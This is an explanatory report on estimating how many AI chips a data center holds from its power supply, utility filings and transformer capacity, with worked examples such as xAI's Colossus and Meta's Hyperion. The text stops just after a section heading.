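# Estimating how many AI chips a data center holds from its power supply and cooling equipment

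## How a data center's power and cooling relate to the chips inside it

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Data centers that serve AI companies hold many thousands of accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialized for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Operators seldom publish how many accelerators a site holds, and the chips are indoors, out of view. Electricity and heat are harder to hide because they pass through large outdoor machinery, much of which is recorded in utility filings and permits. An analyst who can work out how much power a site takes in, or how much heat it can remove, can estimate the number of chips by dividing that figure by the rough amount that one chip and its supporting equipment require.

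This section measures power in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, roughly the demand of a thousand American homes. The Institute for Progress's *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) explains that the industry sizes data centers by power rather than floor area.

### From the transmission line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at hundreds of thousands of volts and enters the chip at about one volt. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. The loss in a cable grows with the square of the current, so engineers keep the voltage high until the power is close to the machines that use it. High voltage is dangerous near people and needs heavy insulation, so they lower it in stages.

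*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how power usually gets from the grid to the data halls. Campuses that need more than about 100 MW tend to sit near transmission lines of 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts. An on-site substation, a yard of large transformers and switches, lowers the voltage to a medium voltage, commonly 11, 25 or 33 kilovolts. Switchgear (metal cabinets of breakers and meters) distributes the power to smaller transformers beside each data hall, which lower the voltage to 415 volts. A diesel generator usually stands next to each of these transformers in case the grid fails.

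Here the power splits between the cooling equipment and the computers. The computers' share goes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries keep them running for the minute or so that the generators need to start, and then through distribution units to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. Inside the rack, power supply units convert alternating current to direct current, and voltage regulators next to the chip lower the voltage a final time. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the processor's operating voltage as 0.8 to 1.2 volts, and *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 volts for the newer designs it covers. At 0.7 volts, a chip that uses 700 watts draws 1,000 amperes.

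Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Grid to Chip* that a rack drawing a full megawatt would need about 20,000 amperes on the conventional 48-volt supply. Because of such high currents, designers are moving toward 800-volt direct current inside the building, with fewer power conversions along the way. Some sites also have behind-the-meter generation, which means power plants on or beside the site whose output never passes through the utility's meter.

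Only part of the power supplied to a data center reaches its AI chips. Each conversion loses a little as heat, the cooling equipment uses some, and a good part of what reaches the racks goes to equipment other than accelerators. Estimating the number of chips from a figure in megawatts therefore requires knowing which point between the site's supply and the chips the figure refers to.

### From the chip to the open air

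Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because the chip does no mechanical work, stores almost no energy, and sends out its results as signals that carry negligible power. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) states that one kilowatt of electricity into computing equipment yields about one kilowatt of heat. Most of the electricity that the cooling system uses also becomes waste heat, according to *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021).

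In a modern AI data center, coolant absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then leaves the rack and transfers the heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it out of the server rooms. In older or less dense halls, fans blow hot air out of the servers, and indoor cooling units transfer the heat from that air to the water. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two common ways to remove the heat from the water. Both use a chiller, which is in effect a very large refrigerator. A refrigerant absorbs heat from the building's water and evaporates, a compressor raises its pressure and temperature, and a condenser releases the heat. In an air-cooled chiller, fans draw outside air over the condenser. A water-cooled chiller transfers the heat to another loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the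 water evaporates and cools the rest.

Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers release heat or water vapor into the atmosphere, so they have to stand in the open, on the roof or beside the building, where outsiders can see them. Data centers need this equipment because blowing warm air out through the walls can't remove enough heat at AI power densities.

Power and cooling capacity are therefore two measures of the same load. Servers that draw 100 MW give off about 100 MW of heat, and they would overheat without equipment to remove it. An operator with cooling for 100 MW cannot run 300 MW of servers, even if the substation can supply that much power. The two capacities are close but not identical. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centers, places a site's cooling capacity between the power of its computing equipment and the power of the whole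 site. The cooling must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, but not from equipment such as outdoor transformers, which release their heat directly into the air. Engineers also add spare capacity to the electrical and cooling systems separately, so estimates based on power and on cooling can differ for the same building without either being wrong.

### The basic formula

The arithmetic needs a few fixed terms. *Facility power* is the most electricity the whole site can draw, including cooling and electrical losses. *IT power* is the part of it available to computing equipment: servers, storage and networking. (SemiAnalysis and much of the trade write "critical IT power".)

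*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the energy a facility uses over some period, usually a year, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same period. A PUE of 1 would mean that no energy went to cooling or losses. Because PUE is an average and sizing a site requires a ratio of maximums, Epoch AI uses *peak PUE*, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the yearly figure because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

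A chip's *thermal design power* (TDP) is the maximum sustained power the manufacturer rates it for. An AI server also contains general-purpose processors, memory and networking parts. The *server overhead* is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, so TDP times server overhead gives the server power per chip. The data center also has storage machines, management servers and network switches outside the AI servers. The *IT overhead* accounts for these and is the total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers.

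Joining two of Epoch AI's equations gives the formula on which everything else depends:

**chips = facility power / (peak PUE × IT overhead × server power per chip)**

Dividing facility power by peak PUE removes cooling and losses, leaving IT power. Dividing IT power by the IT overhead gives the power of the AI servers alone, and dividing that by server power per chip gives the number of chips. If the estimate starts from chillers or cooling towers, dividing cooling capacity by a *cooling overhead* gives IT power, and the remaining steps are the same.

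The result is the number of chips the site could run at full rated power, which may be well above the number it has. It also assumes that the IT power goes to AI servers and their supporting equipment, with no large share set aside for ordinary computing, and that the analyst has identified the right chip. An analyst cannot confirm either assumption from the power supply. A megawatt can run many small accelerators or fewer large ones, so the analyst has to determine the chip type from other evidence, such as purchase records or the date a building opened.

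Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often report a data center's computing capacity instead of its number of chips. The usual unit is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a site's total operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵. This is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which applies only with sparsity, a shortcut that most large training runs do not use. A site with 100,000 H100e may hold far fewer than 100,000 chips if they are of a newer generation.

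### Four quantities behind one figure

When a company or newspaper describes a "300-megawatt data center", the number can refer to any of four things. Using the wrong one is probably the easiest mistake to make with the formula.

*Power requested* is what the developer has asked a utility to supply, which can be much more than the utility delivers. In May 2025, the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that the site of xAI's Colossus cluster was receiving 150 MW and that xAI had requested another 150 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The correct figure for the site that month was therefore 150 MW if it measured power delivered, or 300 MW if it included the additional request. Some requests never lead to a building, and Song and colleagues note that part of the queue for grid connections is speculative.

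*Equipment installed* means the transformers, generators, chillers and towers on the site. It sets a physical limit, but operators buy spare units so that the computers keep running if a unit fails. In Memphis the second 150 MW required a new substation, which was still under construction when the utility made its announcement.

*Servers installed* is the quantity most people want, but it is the only one of the four with no outward sign of its own. Large sites fill in stages, hall by hall, so a finished building with all its chillers in place may be full of accelerators or may not have received them yet.

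*Electricity drawn* is the power the site uses at a given moment. Its computers rarely all run at full load at the same time. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that ordinary cloud computing typically uses 50 to 60% of the available IT power, and AI training more than 80%.

Mistaking a data center's average power draw for its capacity leads to an undercount of its chips. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes a cluster of 20,480 H100s that requires 28.4 MW of IT power. At 80% utilization and a PUE of 1.25, the cluster draws an average of about 28.4 MW from the grid. The two figures match only because 0.8 times 1.25 equals one. An analyst who mistook the average draw for facility power capacity and applied the formula with the same PUE would estimate 16,384 chips, a fifth too few.

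The four quantities often run in descending order, from the power requested down to the power drawn, but on-site generation can change the order. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site, where the permits on offer had covered 15. Requests to the utility don't include power from such turbines, so a site can install and draw more power than it requested from the grid.

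SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial database, separates the quantities by tracking each site through five stages, using different evidence for each stage. Property records and permits cover the first stage, and satellite images of the ground works cover the second. The size of the generator yards and cooling plant gives the design capacity. Utility filings indicate when a site has power, and records of power draw and chip shipments indicate when its servers are running.

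### Who makes these estimates

The practice is recent. In *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry for AI governance, Pilz and Heim (2023) chose megawatts as one of the best available proxies for computing capacity because operators rarely publish the performance of their hardware. They divided 20 MW, the size of a typical new data center at the time, by the 10.2 kW of an eight-chip Nvidia server, then multiplied by eight to get about 16,000 H100s. This is the basic formula with peak PUE and IT overhead both set to one, so it overstates the count, and they labeled it a simplified estimate. They also named the proxy's main weaknesses: efficiency improves with each generation, different sites use different hardware, and published figures mix capacity with consumption.

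SemiAnalysis took up the question for commercial reasons. By March 2024, Patel and colleagues were combining a database of more than 3,500 North American data centers with estimates of the power AI chips would need, to find out whether the data centers could supply enough. The firm now tracks more than 5,000 facilities and sells the results to cloud companies, equipment makers and investors.

The main public source is a free database that Epoch AI opened on November 4, 2025, with 13 large American sites, and announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI sizes the sites largely from cooling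 equipment visible in satellite images, and checks the results against permits and company statements.

Researchers have disagreed about whether satellite images can support a numerical estimate. Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that chip quantity, chip type and power consumption are difficult to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists study, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, acknowledges that GPUs are not visible in satellite images but supports using such images for broad estimates of capacity and for checking company announcements.

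Another group wants these estimates for arms control. If states agreed to limit AI development, each would need a way to check what the others declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing such agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption. One advantage of electricity data is that it is less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier for the parties to share, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty.

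Much of this work is about finding hidden sites, for which rough conversions from power to chips are good enough. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 MW for 10,000, or 1 kW per chip. Both cite the same Nvidia data sheet, but the second figure is rounder. In a check on a declared number of chips, using 1 kW instead of 1.3 kW would inflate the estimate by about 30%.

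## What utility load requests and grid interconnection filings say about capacity

For a site on the public grid, the earliest written evidence of facility power is the paperwork between the developer and the utility. These documents accumulate over several years, and the megawatt figure can mean something different in each one. Most of the measurements below come from two American grid operators: ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, and PJM, whose region stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. Both call the power that customers draw *load*.

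| Document | Figure in megawatts | Who publishes it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load inquiry or request | Requested peak, sometimes with the load expected in the first year | Grid operators, as regional totals | Barely; the developer can withdraw |
| Interconnection study | Load the grid can serve, often year by year | Grid operators, mostly as totals | Reserves grid capacity once the developer posts security |
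| Service agreement | Contracted demand, ramp schedule, minimum billed demand | Usually nobody, though the standard terms are public | A contract, with charges for leaving early |
| Regulatory docket | Any of the above, often blacked out, plus new power plants and lines | State utility commission | The commission's order binds the utility |
| Energization notice | Load with permission to draw power | Grid operators, as totals | A permission, with no duty to use it |

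### From the first request to the first power

A project begins when a developer asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size by a certain date, which costs little. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a load forecast that Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues prepared with ERCOT, used a log of 244 such requests. The log listed the type of facility, its expected start date, the megawatts expected at that date and its map coordinates. Even in that log, most of the large projects with start dates from 2027 to 2032 had nothing to identify them. Outsiders get less information. The website lli-radar, in *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, describes ERCOT's slide decks of totals as the only public record of the queue.

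Load requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, totaled about 474 gigawatts (GW) in June 2026, about 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update*, a briefing by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate (Vegas, 2026). Most of these projects are at an early stage. According to its monthly report for April, ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of the 445.8 GW requested at that point (ERCOT, 2026).

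In the interconnection study, engineers simulate whether the lines and transformers can carry the new load and what the utility would have to build. Texas is moving from separate studies to a joint one, Batch Zero, for loads of 75 MW and above. Its most useful result for sizing a site is each project's allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032, which in effect caps the site's growth. To take part, a developer must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 300 MW site. That is less than 0.2% of the site's capital cost, which would be about $9 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. ERCOT's sample checks of purchase orders, land agreements and construction contracts are probably better evidence than the deposit that a developer means to build.

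When ERCOT approves only part of a request, it moves the remainder back to the category for loads without studies, according to its operational overview for June (ERCOT, 2026). A project that asked for 600 MW and won approval for 400 MW would appear as 400 MW in one category and 200 MW in another, so anyone who found only one entry could underestimate the full request.

The service agreement, which is the customer's contract for power, sets the *contracted demand*, the most the customer may draw, and a *ramp schedule* for raising that limit over the first years. Many agreements also set a *minimum billed demand*, which the customer pays for whether or not it uses the power. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis of data centers that build their own power plants, reports that the utility AEP Ohio requires data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for 12 years.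 A customer that requests 300 MW would pay for at least 255 MW. This makes padding a request expensive, so a figure from such a utility deserves more trust than one from a utility that bills only for use.

Even a contract doesn't fix the date when new load will arrive. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that AEP's Texas subsidiary had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, but that AEP says the timing depends on available resources.

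If serving the customer requires new power plants or a contract outside the standard terms, the utility usually needs its state commission's approval. The commission opens a docket, a public case file to which the utility, the commission's staff and outside groups submit testimony. Finally, the grid operator gives permission to energize. A meter then records the power the site draws, but one customer's readings are normally confidential.

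### Turning a filing into facility power

Contracted demand is the best starting figure. The utility measures it where its lines enter the site, so it includes power for cooling and most electrical losses, and the analyst has to divide it by peak PUE to estimate the power available to IT equipment. If only the minimum billed demand is public, dividing it by the percentage in the utility's standard terms gives the contracted demand. A study allocation is the next best choice. A request alone is useful mainly as an upper limit.

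The ramp schedule matters whenever the estimate is for a particular date. If a contract allows 60 MW in the first year, 180 MW in the second and 300 MW from the third, an estimate for the eighteenth month should use no more than 180 MW, even if the announcement gives a higher figure. Grid planners doubt even that pace. Mooney (2026) states in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* that PJM imposed a minimum of 36 months between a data center's first power and its full demand. In Texas, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) found in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* that large loads due between 2022 and 2024 entered service about 220 days late on average. For a site with no later evidence, it is reasonable to move the whole schedule back by six or seven months.

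PJM's published forecasts are harder to interpret because PJM has already discounted the requests behind them. It assumes that a data center will use 70% of its final capacity unless the utility can justify a different figure, so a 300 MW site enters the forecast as 210 MW. One of its published tables also leaves out growth that the ordinary forecast already captures from past trends. In Mooney's worked example, that table shows 310 for the last forecast year, when total data center load is 550. An analyst who used either reduced figure as a site's facility power would undercount its chips.

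Some requests cover several buildings. If a 600 MW request covers four buildings of the same design and two of them have roofs, 300 MW is a fair first guess for the finished pair. The ramp schedule often helps, since a 150 MW step may correspond to one building. Estimating a single tenant's share is harder, because the landlord may hold the contract for the whole campus and divide the power among AI companies and other customers through private leases. In that case, the utility's figure can support an estimate of the chips on the campus, but not of how many one tenant has.

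A utility's new power plant feeds the whole grid, so its capacity is not the load of the customer that prompted it. Behind-the-meter generation serves the site, but utility filings may leave it out. Thomas identified such plants largely from permits and company filings. One is a 366 MW gas plant at Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, that will run entirely off the grid for its first five years. An estimate based only on grid load would miss all of that power.

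Adding on-site generation to contracted demand can also overstate capacity. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, turbines let training start before the full grid connection was ready. If such turbines become backup once the grid can supply the whole site, adding both sources counts the same servers twice. The analyst has to establish whether both will supply the site at the same time.

### Entergy Louisiana's filings for Hyperion

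Meta is building Hyperion, a very large data center, in Richland Parish in northern Louisiana. The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, needed approval for the power plants and lines to serve it. The site's load is redacted in the resulting docket, U-37425, which otherwise contains thousands of pages of the kind of evidence analysts look for.

*Direct Testimony* (Kunkel, 2025), given for two groups that opposed the application, redacts the data center's load in megawatts in its public version. It also redacts the data center's share of Entergy's forecast energy sales, the peak demand of the largest existing customer on the same rate, and the comparison between that customer and Hyperion, any of which might have let a reader work out the load. The testimony names the data center customer as Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, while Entergy's application refers only to "the Customer" and "the Project".

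The largest public figure in the case is the combined capacity of three new gas plants, 2,262 MW. People tend to report it as the size of the data center. For example, the 2.3 GW in the headline *Meta, Entergy Move To Force Approval For 2.3 Gw A.I. Data Center*, from the campaign group Alliance for Affordable Energy, is probably the plants' capacity, rounded.

There are good reasons to treat the data center's load and the plants' capacity as separate figures. Two of the three plants will stand beside the data center, but the third will be at Waterford, another Entergy site, and will start a year later. Entergy also expected to buy energy on the market to serve the load, so the plants need not match it hour by hour. The clearest evidence is that Laidley decided to increase the load during the case, and later testimony still described three plants totaling 2,262 MW, even though Entergy had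 to reopen negotiations over the service agreement.

The plants suggest a load on the order of gigawatts, which rules out a 200 MW site, but we can't tell from them whether the load is 1,800 MW or 2,500 MW. If it were 1,800 MW, using 2,262 MW in the formula would overstate the number of chips by 26%, before any error from PUE or chip type.

Other figures in the record are no better as substitutes. The service agreement runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, and includes minimum monthly charges. Entergy designed those charges to recover the cost of the new equipment, not as a fixed percentage of contracted demand, so the method that works for AEP Ohio fails here. According to S&P Global, the later settlement required minimum bills that cover the full cost of the three generators, which again ties the payment to the plants. Entergy announced a subsequent agreement that includes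 Meta's support for up to 2,500 MW of additional solar power. Adding that to the gas plants' capacity would more than double Hyperion's apparent size, even though the number of servers would be the same.

The docket establishes the location, the customer, the dates of the plants, and the existence of new transmission built for this customer alone. An analyst can use these facts to determine which equipment to look for and when.

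### How much of the requested load reaches the meter

Grid operators have begun to compare the power customers request with the power they draw. In the April 2025 forecast update, Vegas and colleagues reported that Texas data centers with start dates from 2022 to 2024 had drawn 49.8% of the load they requested. They also found that, of the load due in 2024 that was backed by a letter from a utility officer instead of a signed contract, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. ERCOT's adjusted forecast applies both reductions, so it counts a data center supported only by a letter at about 28% of its request.

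The 55.4% figure largely reflects projects that were late or never came. It is reasonable for regional planning, but an analyst looking at a finished building shouldn't apply it, because that project is already known to exist. ERCOT considered a newer rate of this kind, but its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) recommended using the loads that qualified for Batch Zero instead.

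Rosenberg and colleagues used meter readings from 54 Texas data centers to compare each site's highest draw with its authorized connection. On average, the highest draw rose for the first year or two and then leveled off at 40% to 50% of the authorized connection. That range is weak evidence about AI campuses, because only six of the 54 sites were AI facilities, while 28 were for cloud computing and 13 mined cryptocurrency. The average also includes only sites with at least four and a half years of readings, so they were all drawing power by early 2021, well before the current rush to build for AI. Because AI training runs nearer to full power than cloud computing does, a fully occupied training site may well come much closer to its authorized connection.

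The choice of peak affects the estimate almost as much as the choice of site. By June 2026, ERCOT had approved 8,926 MW of large loads to energize. The loads' individual peaks that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44% of the approved total. ERCOT's April report instead used each load's all-time peak and counted 5.9 GW in operation and 3.2 GW approved but not running, which puts the share in operation at 65%. The approved total was nearly the same in both reports, so the difference comes mostly from the choice of peak. The all-time peak is better for estimating chip counts, because a site that once drew 200 MW must have had the equipment to use it, and a month of lower draw doesn't mean that equipment is gone.

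PJM's comparison of forecast and measured peaks seems to show the opposite. Its staff now publish this comparison every May, using readings from the utilities (Boyd 2026, *Data Center Accuracy Report*). The first edition (PJM 2026) covers July 2025. In the four utility zones with published readings, the measured peak was 8,167 MW, about 8% above the forecast of 7,566 MW. In Dominion's zone, which includes the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, the measured peak was 12% above the forecast.

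These results are consistent with those from Texas. PJM compared the load with a forecast made only months earlier, when many of the data centers were already running and the utilities knew how much power they used, whereas ERCOT compared it with the customers' original requests. A utility's forecast for next summer may therefore be quite accurate even if a developer's request for a new campus is twice what the campus will draw. Boyd also cautions that the earlier forecasts may include large customers other than data centers.

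A low power reading at a single site can have several causes. A data center with a contract for 300 MW might have a highest recorded draw of 135 MW because half its halls are empty, because it asked for more power than its design needs, or because its servers are seldom all busy at once. Only the first two explanations mean fewer chips than the contract suggests, and scaling the contract down to 45% by default would assume one of them without evidence. It is safer to treat 135 MW as a floor for the site's facility power and 300 MW as a ceiling, and to narrow the range with evidence about the building. The ceiling holds only if the site has no generation of its own.

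The date a site first draws power is also a poor guide to when computing began. Rosenberg and colleagues counted the days between each site's first electricity use and the point where its load suggested real operation. For the six AI sites the median was zero days, but the slowest quarter took at least 686, so a site can be connected to the grid for almost two years with little equipment inside.

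Developers often ask several utilities to power the same project and build wherever power is available first. RTO Insider cites a former senior director at Google who thought this could produce five to ten times more requests than data centers. Duplicates can therefore inflate regional totals, but dividing a known site's request by that ratio would be a mistake. If a developer requests 300 MW in three places and builds in one, the finished site is still 300 MW.

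Several filings may concern the same land. A developer may replace a 200 MW request with one for 500 MW, or file for a second phase that it may never build. Adding these requests together overstates the site's capacity. Stover and Patria (2026, *LAS Meeting*), who are preparing an independent forecast for PJM, separate duplicates from requests that a developer files to keep its options open. An analyst can do the same on a small scale by matching parcels, dates and substations, then counting only the phases under construction.

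### Hidden names, federal rules and records abroad

An analyst can't use even a precise figure until they connect it to a site, and utilities often file under a code name or a shell company's name. A notice by Entergy Louisiana in the Madison Journal, a local newspaper, describes the customer for another set of power plants as "a new customer proposing to site a facility in northeast Louisiana". The parish, the date and the planned lines may be enough to match such a notice to land clearing in satellite images. Opponents' filings often identify the project more directly. The title of the Hyperion docket refers only to a single customer, but the two groups for which Kunkel testified, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, put Meta, the project and the parish in the full title of their *Motion for Investigation* (2026).

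Opponents cannot always force disclosure of the number. The same groups wanted the commission to make Laidley and Meta parties to the case so that they could demand documents from them. According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*, the groups had to ask the commissioners to reconsider that question in April 2025. PJM's accuracy report also withholds the reading for Baltimore, because all of the load there belongs to one customer. The regional total would therefore have revealed the size of a site.

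Grid operators are collecting more detail. PJM asks utilities for the customer's name, the physical location and the type of load in its new request template, which Mooney (2026) presented in June. In August the governor of Texas ordered regulators to verify data center projects, including their owners, expected power use and on-site generation. Utility Dive reports that officials were aiming to file the results by December 10, 2026. It is uncertain how much of this information will be public for individual sites.

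Federal rules for large loads are still being developed. States regulate most retail electricity service, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission. By July 2026 FERC had ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or change how they treat large loads. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* describes one of the first responses, from MISO, whose region runs from Manitoba to Louisiana. MISO plans a separate, faster study for large loads and the generation dedicated to them, and an option for non-firm service, which the grid operator can interrupt when capacity is short. If customers choose that option, filings may contain both a firm and a non-firm figure for one site. The sum of the two is the better guide to the site's facility power, because the site can draw that much for most of the year.

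The DATA Act, a bill in the US Senate, could remove some sites from these records. Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, describes it as an incentive for data centers and other heavy electricity users to build power systems off the grid. A campus with no grid connection would have no interconnection study and no contracted demand with a utility.

Records outside the United States are less consistent. The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report that figure every year. The figure would be almost ideal for estimating chip counts because it needs no correction for PUE, but the EU's public database gives only national and EU-wide totals. Epoch AI, which relies on local permits for much of its US work, notes that publication rules vary especially widely between countries. In China and the Gulf states, where governments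 own most large utilities, a contested case like the one in Louisiana is unlikely to reveal a customer's plans. Estimates there are more likely to start from the equipment at the site.

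## Estimating capacity from substations, transformers and generators

When a utility redacts a site's contracted load, or the developer builds something different from what the contract describes, an analyst can estimate the site's capacity from its power equipment. All the grid power a large site uses passes through transformers, so adding up their maximum ratings gives an upper limit on how much the site can draw from the grid. The capacity of the site's generators provides a second figure, which their air permits often list.

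### Counting transformers from above

A typical American substation is a flat gray lot near the data halls. The Federation of American Scientists study describes what to look for: steel gantries (which support the wires), busbars (metal conductors that link the equipment) and box-shaped transformers. A switchyard also has gantries and busbars, but it only routes power between lines at the same voltage, so it generally has no transformers. A switchyard's size is a poor guide to a data center's load because much of the power crossing it may go to other customers.

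Large transformers are steel tanks of oil with radiators on their sides. They usually stand in a row, often with concrete firewalls between them that make them easier to count. At the highest voltages, utilities often use three single-phase tanks as one transformer and may keep a fourth as a spare. Counting the four tanks as separate transformers would quadruple the estimate. Shunt reactors also look much like transformers, but they help control voltage and supply no power.

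According to the Federation's study, identifying a substation requires imagery with a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or finer. At 50 centimeters, an 8-meter transformer tank is 16 pixels long, which is enough to count it but not to measure it well. Seeing details such as radiators requires 30 centimeters or better. The exact rating is on a nameplate that only someone on the ground can read.

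### What sets a transformer's rating

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is voltage times current, times the square root of three in an ordinary three-phase system. Megawatts measure only the part of that product that does useful work. The ratio of megawatts to MVA is the *power factor*, and 0.95 is a reasonable assumption for a data center.

Current heats a transformer's windings, and their paper insulation ages faster as it gets hotter, so the transformer's rating is the load it can carry continuously without exceeding a set temperature. Better cooling therefore raises the rating of the same machine. A common design carries 60 MVA when oil and air circulate naturally, 80 MVA with one set of fans running and 100 MVA with two. The industry writes these ratings as 60/80/100. The highest figure is the right one for a capacity estimate, since using the first would miss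 40% of the capacity.

A transformer's physical size is a rougher clue to its rating. If one transformer were an exact enlargement of another, its rating would grow with the fourth power of its length, because the core's cross-section limits the voltage and the windings' cross-section limits the current. Overestimating the length by 10% would then overestimate the rating by 46%. In an image with 50-centimeter pixels, misplacing each end of an 8-meter tank by one pixel could inflate the estimated rating by about 60%. Real transformers don't scale so neatly, partly because higher voltages need more insulation and therefore a larger tank for the same rating. Finding a similar transformer with a known rating, ideally from the same utility, is better than relying on measurement alone.

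A transformer's input and output voltages narrow the range further. Medium-voltage switchgear seldom carries more than about 4,000 amperes, so a single output connection can deliver roughly 76 MVA at 11 kilovolts or 229 MVA at 33 kilovolts. A 100 MVA transformer with a single 11-kilovolt output is therefore unlikely. On the input side, a line carrying 1,000 amperes delivers 239 MVA at 138 kilovolts and 866 MVA at 500 kilovolts. Grid maps often give a line's voltage, and taller towers and longer insulators suggest a higher voltage.

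Line voltage can show that a claimed load is feasible, but can't confirm it. In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, posted that a 500-kilovolt connection would bring almost 1 GW more to Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that supplies the region's power, had given no figure in megawatts. A gigawatt is about 1,200 amperes at 500 kilovolts, which one line can carry. At 138 kilovolts it would be about 4,200 amperes, too much for an ordinary line. Musk's figure is plausible, but the same 500-kilovolt line could also supply a much smaller load.

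### Firm capacity

With a count and a rating, the arithmetic is short:

**firm MW = (number of transformers − spares) × MVA rating × power factor**

Three 100 MVA transformers at a power factor of 0.95 can deliver 285 MW. If the designers hold one in reserve, the site can count on 190 MW, which is its firm capacity. When the units differ in size, firm capacity excludes the largest, so two 100 MVA units and one 60 MVA unit give 152 MW.

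Whether a substation keeps a spare transformer affects the estimate far more than the power factor does. At the 1.3 kW per H100 that Scher and Thiergart allow, 190 MW (with a spare) would support about 146,000 chips and 285 MW (without one) about 219,000. Lowering the power factor from 0.95 to 0.90 would reduce either number by only about 5%. A spare matters most in small substations, because reserving one transformer removes half the capacity of a pair but only a sixth of the capacity of a group of six.

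An overhead image seldom reveals which transformer is the spare, because all three may share the load. Each can run at up to two thirds of its rating in normal operation, so that any two can carry everything if the third fails. Designers may also plan for more than 190 MW, since a transformer can run above its rating for some hours, though this ages it faster. Operators that train AI models have another reason to use the reserve. As Thomas notes, a training run can resume from a saved checkpoint, so an outage harms them less than it would harm a company serving customers. Unless an electrical drawing shows the arrangement, 190 MW is probably the best central estimate for this substation, with 285 MW as the ceiling.

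### Shared, unfinished and covered substations

The formula gives the capacity of the substation, which may also serve other customers. According to the Federation's study, a substation next to a data hall may have no connection with it. Overhead cables between the two show that they are connected, but many sites run their cables underground. A substation that was built in the same months as the data halls and stands inside the same fence probably belongs to them. For an older substation, the analyst needs the utility's records.

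Developers also build substations with room to grow. Vacant concrete bases beside the installed transformers indicate how large the site may become, but only the installed transformers count toward current capacity. A yard with four bases but only two 100 MVA transformers has 190 MW of capacity at a power factor of 0.95, or 95 MW if one unit is in reserve. The 380 MW that four transformers could deliver is an estimate of future capacity.

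Transformers are hard to count in some countries because the substations may be indoors. According to Epoch AI, substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings with cables coming out. The Federation's study also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, and suggests that operators in hot, dry countries put them indoors to control the temperature. Many indoor substations use gas-insulated switchgear, which takes up much less room than open-air equipment, so comparing the building's area with that of an open-air American yard would understate its capacity. The best images are from the construction period, before the roof hides the transformers or their foundations. After that, the number and voltage of the incoming lines give only a loose upper limit on capacity.

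A site can combine these difficulties. The developer Khazna announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each at Ajman in the Emirates. A May 2024 image, taken before construction began, shows a white-roofed power station belonging to the local utility beside the plot. The roof hides the equipment. Even if an analyst knew the station's full capacity, it would be a poor estimate of the data center's supply, because the station predates the data center.

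### The three substations at Colossus 1

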